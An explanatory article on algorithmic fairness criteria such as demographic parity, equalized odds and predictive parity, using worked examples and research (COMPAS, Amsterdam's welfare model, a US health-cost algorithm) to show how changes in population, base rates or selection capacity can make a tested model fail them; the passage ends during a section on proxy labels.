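# How a fairness criterion can pass its tests and fail when the population changes

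## What a fairness criterion says and what it leaves open

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions affect different groups of people, and how to measure and reduce unjustified differences in those effects. These decisions include who gets a loan or a job interview, which welfare applications an official investigates, and which defendants a court treats as high risk. Usually a statistical model, trained on records of past cases, gives each person a score, and the organisation acts on everyone whose score passes a cut-off. Deleting sex or race from the records does little to prevent unequal treatment. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, many features that each correlate only slightly with a group can together identify its members with high accuracy.

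Designers compare a system's results across groups using a fairness criterion, which is a condition the results must meet, such as equal selection rates. The criterion stands in for something broader that the designers or the public want, and its wording tends to leave several matters open. A system can meet the criterion on test data and still produce results that nobody wanted when it is used on other people.

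### The measures, from one table

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose which applicants to interview, and someone can later establish who was suitable for the job (in practice, this is often the hard part). Here are invented results for 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and selected (true positives) | 40 | 32 |
| Suitable but rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 8 |
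| Unsuitable but selected (false positives) | 10 | 12 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 48 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question. It is 50% in group A and 40% in group B. A "positive" is anyone the model selects or flags. This is good news for a job applicant but bad news in fraud detection, where a false positive is someone under investigation who did nothing wrong.

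The eight counts are enough to compute all the common measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all selected ÷ whole group | 50/100 = 50% | 44/100 = 44% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| True positive rate | suitable and selected ÷ all suitable | 40/50 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unsuitable but selected ÷ all unsuitable | 10/50 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% |
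| False positive share | unsuitable but selected ÷ whole group | 10/100 = 10% | 12/100 = 12% |
| Positive predictive value | suitable and selected ÷ all selected | 40/50 = 80% | 32/44 = 73% |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. The model fails this criterion because it selects 50% of applicants in group A and 44% in group B. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, and the model meets it exactly. Predictive parity requires that positive predictions be correct equally often in every group. The model fails this criterion too, since 80% of the selected applicants in group A are suitable, compared with 73% in group B.

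Demographic parity is easy to check because it needs no information about who was suitable, but an employer could satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected from both at the same rate. Equalized odds prevents this by comparing suitable people in one group with suitable people in the other. Predictive parity makes a "yes" from the model mean the same thing whichever group the applicant belongs to.

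Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so written criteria allow some difference between groups. The best-known allowance is the four-fifths rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact on a group (EEOC, 2024). Group B's ratio of 0.88 would pass. The rule's legal standing is now in doubt because the Justice Department called the guidelines unlawful in June 2026, according to the US government's personnel office (OPM, 2026).

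These conditions have other names in the research literature. Demographic parity is also called statistical parity or independence, and equalized odds is also called error rate balance or separation. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

### Why a system cannot satisfy all of them

When base rates differ, equalized odds conflicts with both of the other conditions. It conflicts with demographic parity because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate. The selection rate equals the true positive rate times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times one minus the base rate. This gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for group A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 for group B. If a model is better than chance and has equal error rates across groups, unequal base rates must produce unequal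 selection rates.

For predictive parity, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave a one-line identity. Writing p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but differ in p, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never selects an unsuitable person. Even a perfect model would break demographic parity, because it would select exactly the suitable people, who make up half of group A and two-fifths of group B.

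Weaker combinations are possible. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains that equal true positive rates alone can coexist with predictive parity, but false positive rates will then be unequal. Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together, since both concern only the people selected, but the share of suitable people among those rejected will then differ between groups.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Both calculations were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among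 Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With base rates that far apart, Northpointe's result almost guarantees an imbalance like the one ProPublica found.

### What people want and what they write down

Arithmetic cannot determine which side of the COMPAS dispute had the better idea of fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) approached the question through measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with quantities nobody can observe directly. They call such a quantity, for example socioeconomic status, a construct. To measure it, a researcher has to pick something observable, perhaps income, and assume a link between the two. The result is an operationalization, a number that stands for the construct, and it can be wrong in ways that nobody can detect from the number alone. If income is the measure, an artist with inherited wealth and a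 small income is classified as poor.

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct too, and a contested one, meaning that people hold conflicting ideas of what it is. On their reading, ProPublica and Northpointe measured different things. Predictive parity expresses the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone, while equal error rates express the idea that no group should bear more of the mistakes. Choosing between them involves a judgment about values, and Jacobs and Wallach object that the mathematics hides this choice from the people it affects most.

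It helps to distinguish the intended criterion, which is what the designers or the public want the system to achieve, from the written criterion, which is the condition that somebody actually computes. openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*, Amsterdam's guide for its staff, describes how to get from the first to the second. Staff first ask which groups the system might harm and how, then use a "Fairness tree" to choose a matching definition and measure, and after that compare the model's performance across groups.

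Choosing a formula to express a fairness aim still involves judgment. Amsterdam wanted its model for screening welfare applications to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly, and it defined this as equal false positive shares, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Equal false positive rates would have fitted the same aim, arguably better. The share divides wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including those whose applications needed a check. The rate divides them only by those whose applications were in order, so it measures the risk that such a person is wrongly flagged. In the city's first model, the share was 1.3 times as high for applicants without Dutch nationality as for Dutch applicants (17.68% against 13.70%), and the rate was 1.7 times as high (43.88% against 25.86%). But the proportion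 of flagged people who were flagged wrongly was higher for Dutch applicants, at 39.60% against 33.33%.

### The blanks in a written criterion

"The system must not disadvantage any group" states an intention. Even with a more specific requirement, such as "Selection rates must be equal across groups", two careful people could test the same system and reach opposite verdicts. A criterion is incompletely specified when it leaves open any detail that affects the result, and there are at least seven such details.

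| Left open | One way to fill it | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | women and men | Black women and white men |
| Outcome | the person committed a crime | the police arrested the person |
| Measure | false positive share | false positive rate |
| Cut-off | scores above 4 are high risk | scores above 7 are high risk |
| Pool | the usual applicants | the usual applicants plus those from a recruiting drive |
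| Unit | each job separately | all the employer's jobs together |
| Period | one month | one year |

The EEOC guidelines are unusually detailed but still leave some of the choices on this list open. They call for employers to keep records by sex and by a list of racial and ethnic categories, but not by combinations of the two, so an employer could keep every required record without ever calculating a selection rate for Black women. The categories themselves are open to dispute. Jacobs and Wallach count race and gender among the contested constructs, whose meaning varies between cultures and over time, and they prefer people's own reports to inferring group membership from other data.

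The recorded outcome is often a convenient substitute for the one that matters. COMPAS defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which counts false arrests and misses crimes that never led to an arrest.

In the COMPAS case, ProPublica used a cut-off of 4 on a ten-point scale. Its critics thought this was too low and proposed 7. Chouldechova found that the score met predictive parity and had substantially unequal error rates at both cut-offs, so the choice between them mattered little. A cut-off below 4 would have mattered, because the score met predictive parity only at 4 and above.

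Under the guidelines, a large gap in selection rates may not amount to adverse impact if a recruiting programme aimed at women or minorities has made the applicants from those groups untypical, so somebody has to decide which applicants are typical. The guidelines also start from the whole selection process for a job. If that process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine its parts, such as a written test or an interview. A screening model that rejects one group far more often could therefore be part of a process that passes, provided a later stage makes up the difference.

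The choice of period can change a measurement even when every figure is reported correctly. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling window that began when the person submitted the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could receive both payments within one window, and the system would then record a monthly income of £2,000 and cut the benefit. In hiring, the EEOC guidelines allow an employer's record over a longer period to be considered when the numbers are too small to be reliable, but they don't specify how long that period should be.

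Fully specifying a fairness criterion makes it testable, but it can still be a poor stand-in for what people wanted. *Testing discrimination in practice*, the sequel to *Classification* in the same textbook, treats fairness criteria as ways to diagnose possible discrimination and cautions against taking a pass as certification that a system is fair.

### What passing means

Each of these conditions describes a whole population. With two groups, two outcomes and two possible decisions, whether a system meets a condition depends on eight frequencies, one for each cell of the first table. Designers do not have these frequencies for the whole population, so they estimate them from a sample.

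The estimate can be imprecise. If the model's true selection rate in group B is 44%, the number selected in a fresh random sample of 100 applicants will typically differ from 44 by about five. Five fewer selections, with group A unchanged, would lower the impact ratio from 0.88 to 0.78 and turn a pass under the four-fifths rule into a warning. If both groups vary, a model with a true ratio of 0.88 would fall below 0.8 in roughly one such sample in four. Under the EEOC guidelines, a gap that breaches the rule may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

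A larger sample shrinks this kind of error, but the sample still represents only the population it was drawn from. The test population is the people whose data the designers used to check the system, and the deployment population is the people the system then judges. Researchers often call these the source and the target, where the source also supplies the training data. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) observed in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that most published evaluations assume the two populations are statistically identical. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, this is almost never true.

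The population a system is used on can differ from the one it was tested on because an organisation moves the system, for instance from one hospital to another that serves a different community, or because the original population changes. A change in who makes up the population is called a demographic shift, though the term has both a broad and a narrow use.

In the narrow, technical sense of demographic shift, only the shares of the groups change. If the employer's test data were half group A and half group B, and next year's applicants are one quarter A and three quarters B, that is a demographic shift even if the applicants within each group are just like last year's. In symbols, with A now standing for group membership in general, P(A) differs between the test and deployment populations. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) includes the extreme case of a group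 that appears in the target data but not in the source data. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) also use the narrow sense in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, where they study predictions under changes in the composition of protected groups.

In the broad sense, a population change can also include changes within a group, such as in its members' ages or incomes or in its base rate. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) opens with the example of a hospital that tunes a diagnostic model to equalized odds on data from 2019. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one demographic group, while its rate in another has remained stable. This can happen even if each group's share of the hospital's patients stays the same.

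Most real shifts, according to the survey by Barrainkua and colleagues, change both a group's share of the population and the characteristics of its members. They point to the European Union, where refugee movements and internal migration have changed the non-native population considerably within a few years. A city there may find that newcomers make up a larger share of its welfare applicants, and also that they differ in age, work history and needs from the newcomers in its older records.

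## How a change in population moves a fairness measure

In a city like that, several things change at once, and a fairness measure may respond to some of them and not to others. To find out which, it helps to split the population into three parts and change one at a time. Write A for a person's group, Y for the true outcome (1 for people who have it, 0 for people who don't) and X for the features that the model reads, such as age or work history. Then

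P(A, Y, X) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(X | Y, A)

where the bar means "among people with". P(A) gives each group's share of the population, and P(Y | A) gives the base rate in each group. P(X | Y, A) describes the features of people who belong to one group and have the same outcome, such as the work histories of suitable applicants in group B.

The equation holds for any population, but it is an assumption that one part changes while the others stay the same. Researchers have named several such assumptions, including demographic shift in the narrow sense. Another, in the survey by Barrainkua and colleagues, is label shift, where the outcome becomes more or less common while P(X | Y, A) stays the same. Most of the examples below keep the model and its cut-off fixed, so a person with given features gets the same decision in both populations.

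### Only the group shares change

The employer's model from the first example selected 50% of applicants in group A and 44% in group B. With equal numbers of applicants from each, it selects 47% of everyone. If three quarters of next year's applicants belong to group B, the overall rate falls to 45.5%. But the rate within each group stays the same, so the impact ratio is still 0.88.

The same goes for every other measure in that example. Each one looks at people within a single group, so it depends on P(Y | A) and P(X | Y, A) but not on how many people the group contains. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, proved a general version. For a fixed model and any measure of disparity that ignores the groups' relative sizes, the disparity cannot change unless the features or outcomes change within at least one group. A demographic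 shift in the narrow sense therefore cannot, on its own, break demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity between the groups that the criterion lists. (A group that shrinks does become harder to measure, because fewer people go into the estimate.)

Changes in a pooled figure can reveal a gap between groups. Suppose a model selects 80% of people in group 0 and 40% in group 1. If s is group 1's share of the population, the overall selection rate is 0.8 − 0.4 × s, a straight line that falls from 80% to 40% as s goes from 0 to 1. The steepness of the line equals the gap between the two groups' selection rates. Taturyan and colleagues, who use this example, proved that demographic parity holds exactly when the line is flat, meaning that the overall selection rate does not depend on the group shares. They also proved that true positive rates are equal across groups exactly when the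 overall true positive rate does not depend on how the people who have the outcome are split between the groups. They define group fairness as this stability and base a method for training models on it.

In principle, the slope could reveal a disparity even if nobody has recorded each applicant's group. If group 1 makes up 20% of applicants at a branch that selects 72% of all its applicants, and 70% at another branch of the same company that selects 52%, the gap between the groups' selection rates would be 40 percentage points. This works only if each group's applicants are alike at both branches, which is often doubtful.

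If a fairness criterion uses a pooled figure, its result can change when group shares change. For example, a rule might require every group's selection rate to be at least four fifths of the average for all applicants. With the 80% and 40% rates and two groups of equal size, the average is 60%, and group 1 fails with a ratio of 0.67. If group 1 grows to three quarters of the applicants, the average drops to 50% and group 1 passes with a ratio of exactly 0.8, although its selection rate is still 40%. The EEOC's four-fifths rule avoids this because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which gives group 1 a ratio of 0.5 both before and after the change.

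### The base rates change

Now let P(Y | A) change while P(X | Y, A) stays the same. In the hospital example, the disease is more common in one group in 2023 than it was in 2019, but within each group, the records of patients with the disease look the same as they did in 2019.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that a fixed model's true and false positive rates in each group do not change under this assumption. Among the people in a group who have the disease, the features have the same distribution as before. The model gives the same features the same scores, so the scores also have the same distribution, and the same proportion of these people pass the cut-off. That proportion is the true positive rate. The same argument for people without the disease shows that the false positive rate is unchanged. Any gap in these rates between groups therefore stays the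 same size, and a model that met equalized odds on the test population will also meet it on the deployment population.

The other measures mix people who have the outcome with people who don't, so they move. Suppose a hiring model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In the first year 20% of applicants in each group are suitable. In the second year the base rate in group B falls to 10%. Here are the results for 1,000 applicants from each group.

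| | Group A, both years | Group B, first year | Group B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Suitable and selected | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 800 | 800 | 900 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% | 47% |
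| False positive share | 8% | 8% | 9% |

The impact ratio is 1 in the first year. It falls to 0.17/0.24 = 0.71 in the second, below four fifths, even though equalized odds still holds exactly.

#### Selection rates

With p for a group's base rate, the earlier formula for its selection rate has a second form:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The right-hand form is a straight line in p, with a slope equal to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example the slope is 0.7, so when the base rate falls by one percentage point, the selection rate falls by 0.7 points. A better model has a steeper slope, so its selection rate changes more when the base rate changes. A model that selects at random has a slope of zero, so its selection rate stays the same.

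This leads to an impossibility theorem in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. Suppose a model meets demographic parity in two populations, and at least one group's base rate differs between them. Then, with primes marking the second population,

(p′_A − p_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (p′_B − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

Each side is the change in one group's selection rate, so the equation holds only if both rates change by the same amount. This happens if the model is no better than chance in either group, because both sides are then zero. It also happens if only one group's base rate changes and the model is no better than chance in that group. If the model is better than chance in both groups, the two base rates have to change in exactly the right proportion, and nothing ensures that they will.

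The same paper also gives a looser condition for preserving demographic parity, which is that both base rates change by the same factor. This is not enough when the model works better in one group than in the other. Suppose group A has a base rate of 20%, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, and group B has a base rate of 40%, a TPR of 0.54 and an FPR of 0.04. Both have a selection rate of 24%. If both base rates double, group A's selection rate rises to 38% and group B's to 44%. The selection rates would have stayed equal if group B's base rate had risen to 68% instead of 80%.

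The theorem is about exact equality, but a written criterion usually allows some difference. In the hiring example, the base rate in group B could fall from 20% to just over 13% before the impact ratio dropped below 0.8. So a model can still meet the criterion after a modest change in base rates, provided it wasn't already at the limit on the test population.

An organisation can restore equal selection rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but it loses some accuracy by doing so. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, restate the known result that if a model meets demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 60% and 20%, for instance, the error rates must total at least 40 percentage points, and all the errors may fall in one group.

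#### Predictive value and false positive share

The positive predictive value depends on the same three quantities:

PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The effect of a given change in the base rate depends on where it starts. With the same error rates as above, a fall from 60% to 50% lowers the predictive value by about 3 percentage points, from 92% to 89%, while a fall from 20% to 10% lowers it by 20 points. Predictive parity is therefore most sensitive to a change in the base rate when the outcome is rare, as with fraud or an uncommon disease.

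The odds of an outcome are the number of people with it for each person without it. Among the people selected, the odds equal the whole group's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by TPR/FPR. A frozen model keeps TPR/FPR constant, so predictive parity carries over to the new population only if both groups' odds change by the same factor. In the example, predictive parity fails because group B's odds fell from 1:4 to 1:9 while group A's didn't change.

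The false positive share is (1 − p) × FPR, because only people without the outcome can be false positives. It therefore rises when the base rate, p, falls. When fewer applicants in group B are suitable, there are more unsuitable ones for the model to select by mistake, and the share rises from 8% to 9%. Amsterdam chose this measure, so a gap between groups could open there without any change in the risk to people whose applications were in order.

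#### What the invariance is worth

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* recommends equalized odds where people expect base rates to change, because the guarantee still holds after the change without adjustment. That is a good reason if the intended criterion is that suitable people should have the same chance in every group, but not if the employer wanted to interview both groups at similar rates. In the example, group B gets 29% fewer interviews than the year before, yet the result of a test for equalized odds stays the same.

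The guarantee also applies only if nobody updates the model. Suppose the hospital retrains its model so that a score of 50% again means a 50% chance of disease, and keeps its cut-off at 50%. If the base rate in one group has risen from 20% to 33%, the odds of disease have doubled from 1:4 to 1:2, both for the group as a whole and for patients in it with any given set of features. A patient whom the old model scored at 33% now scores 50% and reaches the cut-off. Some healthy patients who used to score below the cut-off now reach it too, so the group's false positive rate rises while the other group's stays the same. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that, for risk scores in general, a group's false positive rate at a given threshold rises steeply with its base rate, which makes it hard to tell whether unequal error rates reflect discrimination or just different distributions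 of risk.

Removing information about group membership from the model doesn't avoid the problem. Many models first convert a person's features into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which they compute the score, and some designers try to make this list look the same for every group. The same arithmetic applies to these representations. Parikh and colleagues proved that if the representations match across whole groups, the model meets demographic parity, but a change in one group's base rate will generally undo the match. If they match only among people with the same outcome, the model meets equalized odds and the match survives the change.

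They also point out that researchers often cause this kind of shift themselves, by adding or removing cases to balance a dataset. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants in each group. The hiring model above would select 45% of both groups and pass with a ratio of 1. Among real applicants, with base rates of 20% and 10%, the ratio would be 0.71 from the first day of use, even though the applicant population had not changed.

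Another of their examples is a disease that becomes more common in one group because doctors have updated the diagnostic criteria to fit that group better. The new criteria probably change more than the base rate. If they include milder cases, the average diagnosed patient is less ill than before and may be harder for the model to recognise. In that case P(X | Y, A) has changed too, and the theorem no longer applies.

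### The mix inside a group changes

Consider a model that flags welfare applications for investigation. The criterion compares residents born in the country with residents born abroad, and requires equal false positive rates. Among residents born in the country, the rate is 10%. Those born abroad include long-settled residents, for whom it is 5%, and recent arrivals, for whom it is 30%. In the test population, long-settled residents make up 80% of the foreign-born applicants whose applications are in order. The rate for the whole foreign-born group is

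0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

and the model passes. A few years later, long-settled residents make up only 40%, and the rate is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%

This is twice the rate for residents born in the country. Nobody changed the model, and a recent arrival with a correct application still has a 30% risk of being investigated.

The invariance theorem doesn't help here because its assumption fails. It requires that foreign-born applicants with correct applications have the same features in both populations, and they don't, since more of them now have the short work histories and recent addresses of new arrivals. With S for the subgroup,

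P(X | Y, A) = sum over subgroups of P(S | Y, A) × P(X | Y, A, S)

The last factor, the features of each subgroup, has stayed the same. The weights P(S | Y, A) have changed, so the left-hand side has too. The weights are calculated only among people with the same outcome, so they can also change when a subgroup's base rate changes but its size doesn't.

If the criterion had listed long-settled residents and recent arrivals as separate groups, this would have been a change in group shares and would not have moved any measure within the listed groups. But the model would have failed the test, because a rate of 30% is far from 5% or 10%. The model already treated the two groups unequally on the day of the test, but the average happened to come out at 10% and concealed this. The central weakness of a criterion with too few groups is that a model can meet it only because the subgroups happen to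 be present in certain proportions, and then fail it when those proportions change.

The reverse can also happen. If the proportions had moved from 40/60 to 80/20, a failing model would have started to pass without treating anybody better. A group's false positive rate stays the same when the mix of subgroups changes only if all its subgroups have the same rate. This is the straight-line result about overall selection rates, applied within a group instead of across the population.

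Splitting the groups further helps only with differences somebody has thought of, and the subgroups that matter may not be demographic. They could be people who applied on paper or patients with early-stage disease.

#### The evidence from medical tests

Doctors have known about this problem for decades. Medical researchers call the true positive rate sensitivity, and one minus the false positive rate specificity. Both usually vary with the population tested, although textbooks often present them as fixed properties of a test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why they vary. Most diseases are a matter of degree and are defined by a cutoff on a scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7 mmol/L for diabetes. Because every measurement has some error, a test is most likely to be wrong about people close to the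 cutoff, so its error rates depend on how many of the people tested are close to it.

In one simulation, the whole distribution of the underlying trait moved up or down while the line separating people with the disease from people without it stayed fixed. As the distribution moved up, more of the people without the disease lay just below the line, so the false positive rate rose. More of the people with the disease lay well above it, so the true positive rate rose too. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% over the range examined. A second simulation used a population with two distinct clusters, one clearly ill and one clearly well. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% in the first simulation and 98% and 99% in the second. The base rate was the same in both, so the difference came entirely from the mix of mild and severe cases.

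The same article describes a hypothetical doctor who reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Those figures come from a study of hospital patients with definite infections and a comparison group from an orthopaedic clinic. In the doctor's own practice, 10% of patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection, so a positive result would be right 78% of the time if the figures held there. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make a positive result right only half the time. A doctor who corrected for the base rate but kept the first study's figures would therefore be far too confident in a positive result.

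Studies of real tests show a similar effect, though it is often modest. Usher-Smith and co-authors cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found a statistically significant link between disease prevalence and the test's sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) also found, in a large sample of diagnostic studies, that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The studies being compared differ in many ways besides prevalence, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause.

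If the review's figures apply to a fairness criterion, a 10-point rise in one group's base rate would raise its false positive rate by 1 to 5 points. If both groups started with a false positive rate of 10%, that group's rate could end up between 11% and 15%. Under the theorem, it would not change. The theorem is a good first approximation when cases become more frequent but not different in kind. It is a poor one when a whole group becomes sicker, poorer or more indebted, because near misses then increase along with cases.

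Parikh and colleagues raise a related objection to enforcing equalized odds by matching the groups' representations among people with the same outcome. If ill patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, the model must give the same representation to patients from different groups whose illness differs in severity. The error rates are then equal, but a given score indicates a different degree of illness in each group, which would mislead a doctor who uses the score to decide whom to treat first.

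#### When the features change first

Sometimes it is more natural to split the population with the features before the outcome: P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | X, A). Suppose a lender starts to attract younger customers, and young customers with a given income and credit history are as likely to repay as before. Then P(X | A) has changed but P(Y | X, A) has not. Researchers call this covariate shift.

Covariate shift usually changes both the base rate and the features of people with each outcome. If younger customers default more often, an influx of them raises the base rate and changes the features of both the customers who default and those who repay. The error rates can then change, so equalized odds may no longer hold. Whether covariate shift or label shift better describes a population change depends on the case. In US census data on income, Chen and colleagues found that differences between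 states looked more like covariate shift, while changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 looked more like label shift.

### A fixed number of places

So far each person's result has depended only on that person's features. Many organisations instead have a set number of places, jobs or investigators, and allocate them to the people with the highest scores. The cut-off then depends on who else applies, so a person's chance of being selected can change even if their own circumstances don't.

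Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for 775 places on a training course. Scores in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and scores in group B evenly from 0 to 80. At a cut-off of t, the course admits 5 × (100 − t) people from group A and 6.25 × (80 − t) from group B. Setting the total to 775 gives t = 20. The course admits 80% of group A and 75% of group B, so the ratio of group B's admission rate to group A's is 0.94.

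The following year the same 1,000 people apply, along with 500 people from a new group C, whose scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100. There are still 775 places. At any cut-off t above 50, the course admits 10 × (100 − t) people from group C, and the total admitted now reaches 775 at t = 57.6.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 20 | 57.6 |
| Group A admitted | 80% | 42% |
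| Group B admitted | 75% | 28% |
| Group C admitted | no applicants | 85% |
| Group B's rate ÷ group A's rate | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Every score in groups A and B is the same as the year before. The ratio of their selection rates has fallen because their scores differ most at the top of the scale. A cut-off of 20 removes similar fractions of the two groups, the lowest fifth of group A and the lowest quarter of group B. A cut-off of 57.6 still selects everyone in group A who scores between 57.6 and 100, but no one in group B scores above 80. The four-fifths rule gives even lower ratios because it compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. That is now group C, at 85%, so the ratio is 0.50 for group A and 0.33 for group B.

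The new group affects A and B only through the cut-off. With the original 1,000 applicants, cutting the course to fewer than 500 places would also have brought the ratio below 0.8. If the course had grown in proportion to its applicants, to about 1,162 places, the cut-off would have risen only to 30 and the ratio would have been 0.89. An organisation that tests a model at one level of demand has tested it at only one cut-off, and in a busier year the cut-off can rise to a score at which the groups are much further apart.

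The earlier result about group shares holds for a fixed cut-off but not for a fixed number of places. The arrival of group C is a purely demographic shift, since nothing changes within A or B, yet it moves a measure that compares the two. Whether equalized odds is met can also change, because a higher cut-off lowers the true and false positive rates in every group, and two groups whose rates match at one cut-off may not match at another.

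### How far a gap can move

If the deployment population isn't known in advance, it may still be possible to say how bad things could get. Chen and colleagues derived upper limits of this kind for a fixed model. For label shift and two groups, the gap in selection rates satisfies

new gap ≤ old gap + b_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + b_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|

where b_A and b_B are the largest changes expected in the two base rates. Each term is the furthest that one group's selection rate can move, and the limit assumes that they move apart.

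In the hiring example, the old gap was zero, group A's base rate didn't change and group B's changed by 0.1. The limit is therefore 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which equals the gap that appeared (24% against 17%). If both base rates could change by up to 0.1, the limit would double to 0.14. The gap reaches 0.14 if group A's base rate rises to 30% and group B's falls to 10%, giving selection rates of 31% and 17% and an impact ratio of 0.55. If both base rates fall by the same amount, no gap appears. As Chen and co-authors note, the limit doesn't depend on the direction of the changes, so it is accurate when the base rates move apart but too pessimistic when they move together.

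A model that better separates people who have the outcome from people who don't has a larger difference between its true and false positive rates. Under the formula, a larger difference means a weaker guarantee about the model's selection rates in a new population.

Under covariate shift, the limit depends on how much the mix of people within each group has changed. The limit is close to the old gap if every kind of person in a group is about as common as before, and much higher if some kinds have become several times more common. It is also higher for a group whose selection rate is close to 50%, because the rate then has the most room to move in both directions. The limit cannot be calculated if the new population includes a kind of person who was absent from the test population.

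These limits are useful for ruling out a model before anyone uses it, when a plausible change in base rates would break the criterion. They are less useful for declaring a model safe, because somebody has to guess the size of the change, and the limits for label shift and covariate shift can't simply be added when both happen at once, as they do in most real cases. They also assume that the decision rule stays the same, so they don't apply when the number of places is fixed.

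For a model that met each criterion on its test population, the table below shows what can happen to the result when one thing changes.

| Criterion | Only group shares change, fixed cut-off | Base rates change, P(X given Y and A) does not | Mix inside a group changes | Fixed places, new applicants raise the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | holds | breaks, unless both selection rates move by the same amount | can break | can break |
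| Equalized odds | holds | holds | can break | can break |
| Predictive parity | holds | breaks, unless the odds change by the same factor in both groups | can break | can break |
| Equal false positive shares | holds | breaks, unless both shares move by the same amount | can break | can break |

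## When the recorded outcome or the recorded group is a stand-in

The calculations so far assumed that the records show who truly had the outcome and which group each person belongs to, but often they show neither. A hospital knows what it spent on a patient but may not know how ill the patient was, and a bank may have no record of its customers' race. Designers then substitute data they do have. A recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters is called a proxy label. A fairness measure computed from a proxy label can be wrong even for the population that supplied the data. It can also differ between two places with identical populations because they keep different records.

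### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems use a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the patients' insurance claims and medical records, so they could compare each score with the patient's later healthcare costs and with how ill the patient was.

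The algorithm did not use race. It predicted total medical cost. At the median score, care for Black patients cost an average of $5,147 a year and care for white patients cost $4,995, which is close to predictive parity for cost. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

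The reason is that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care. If sick people in one group receive less care, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill they are.

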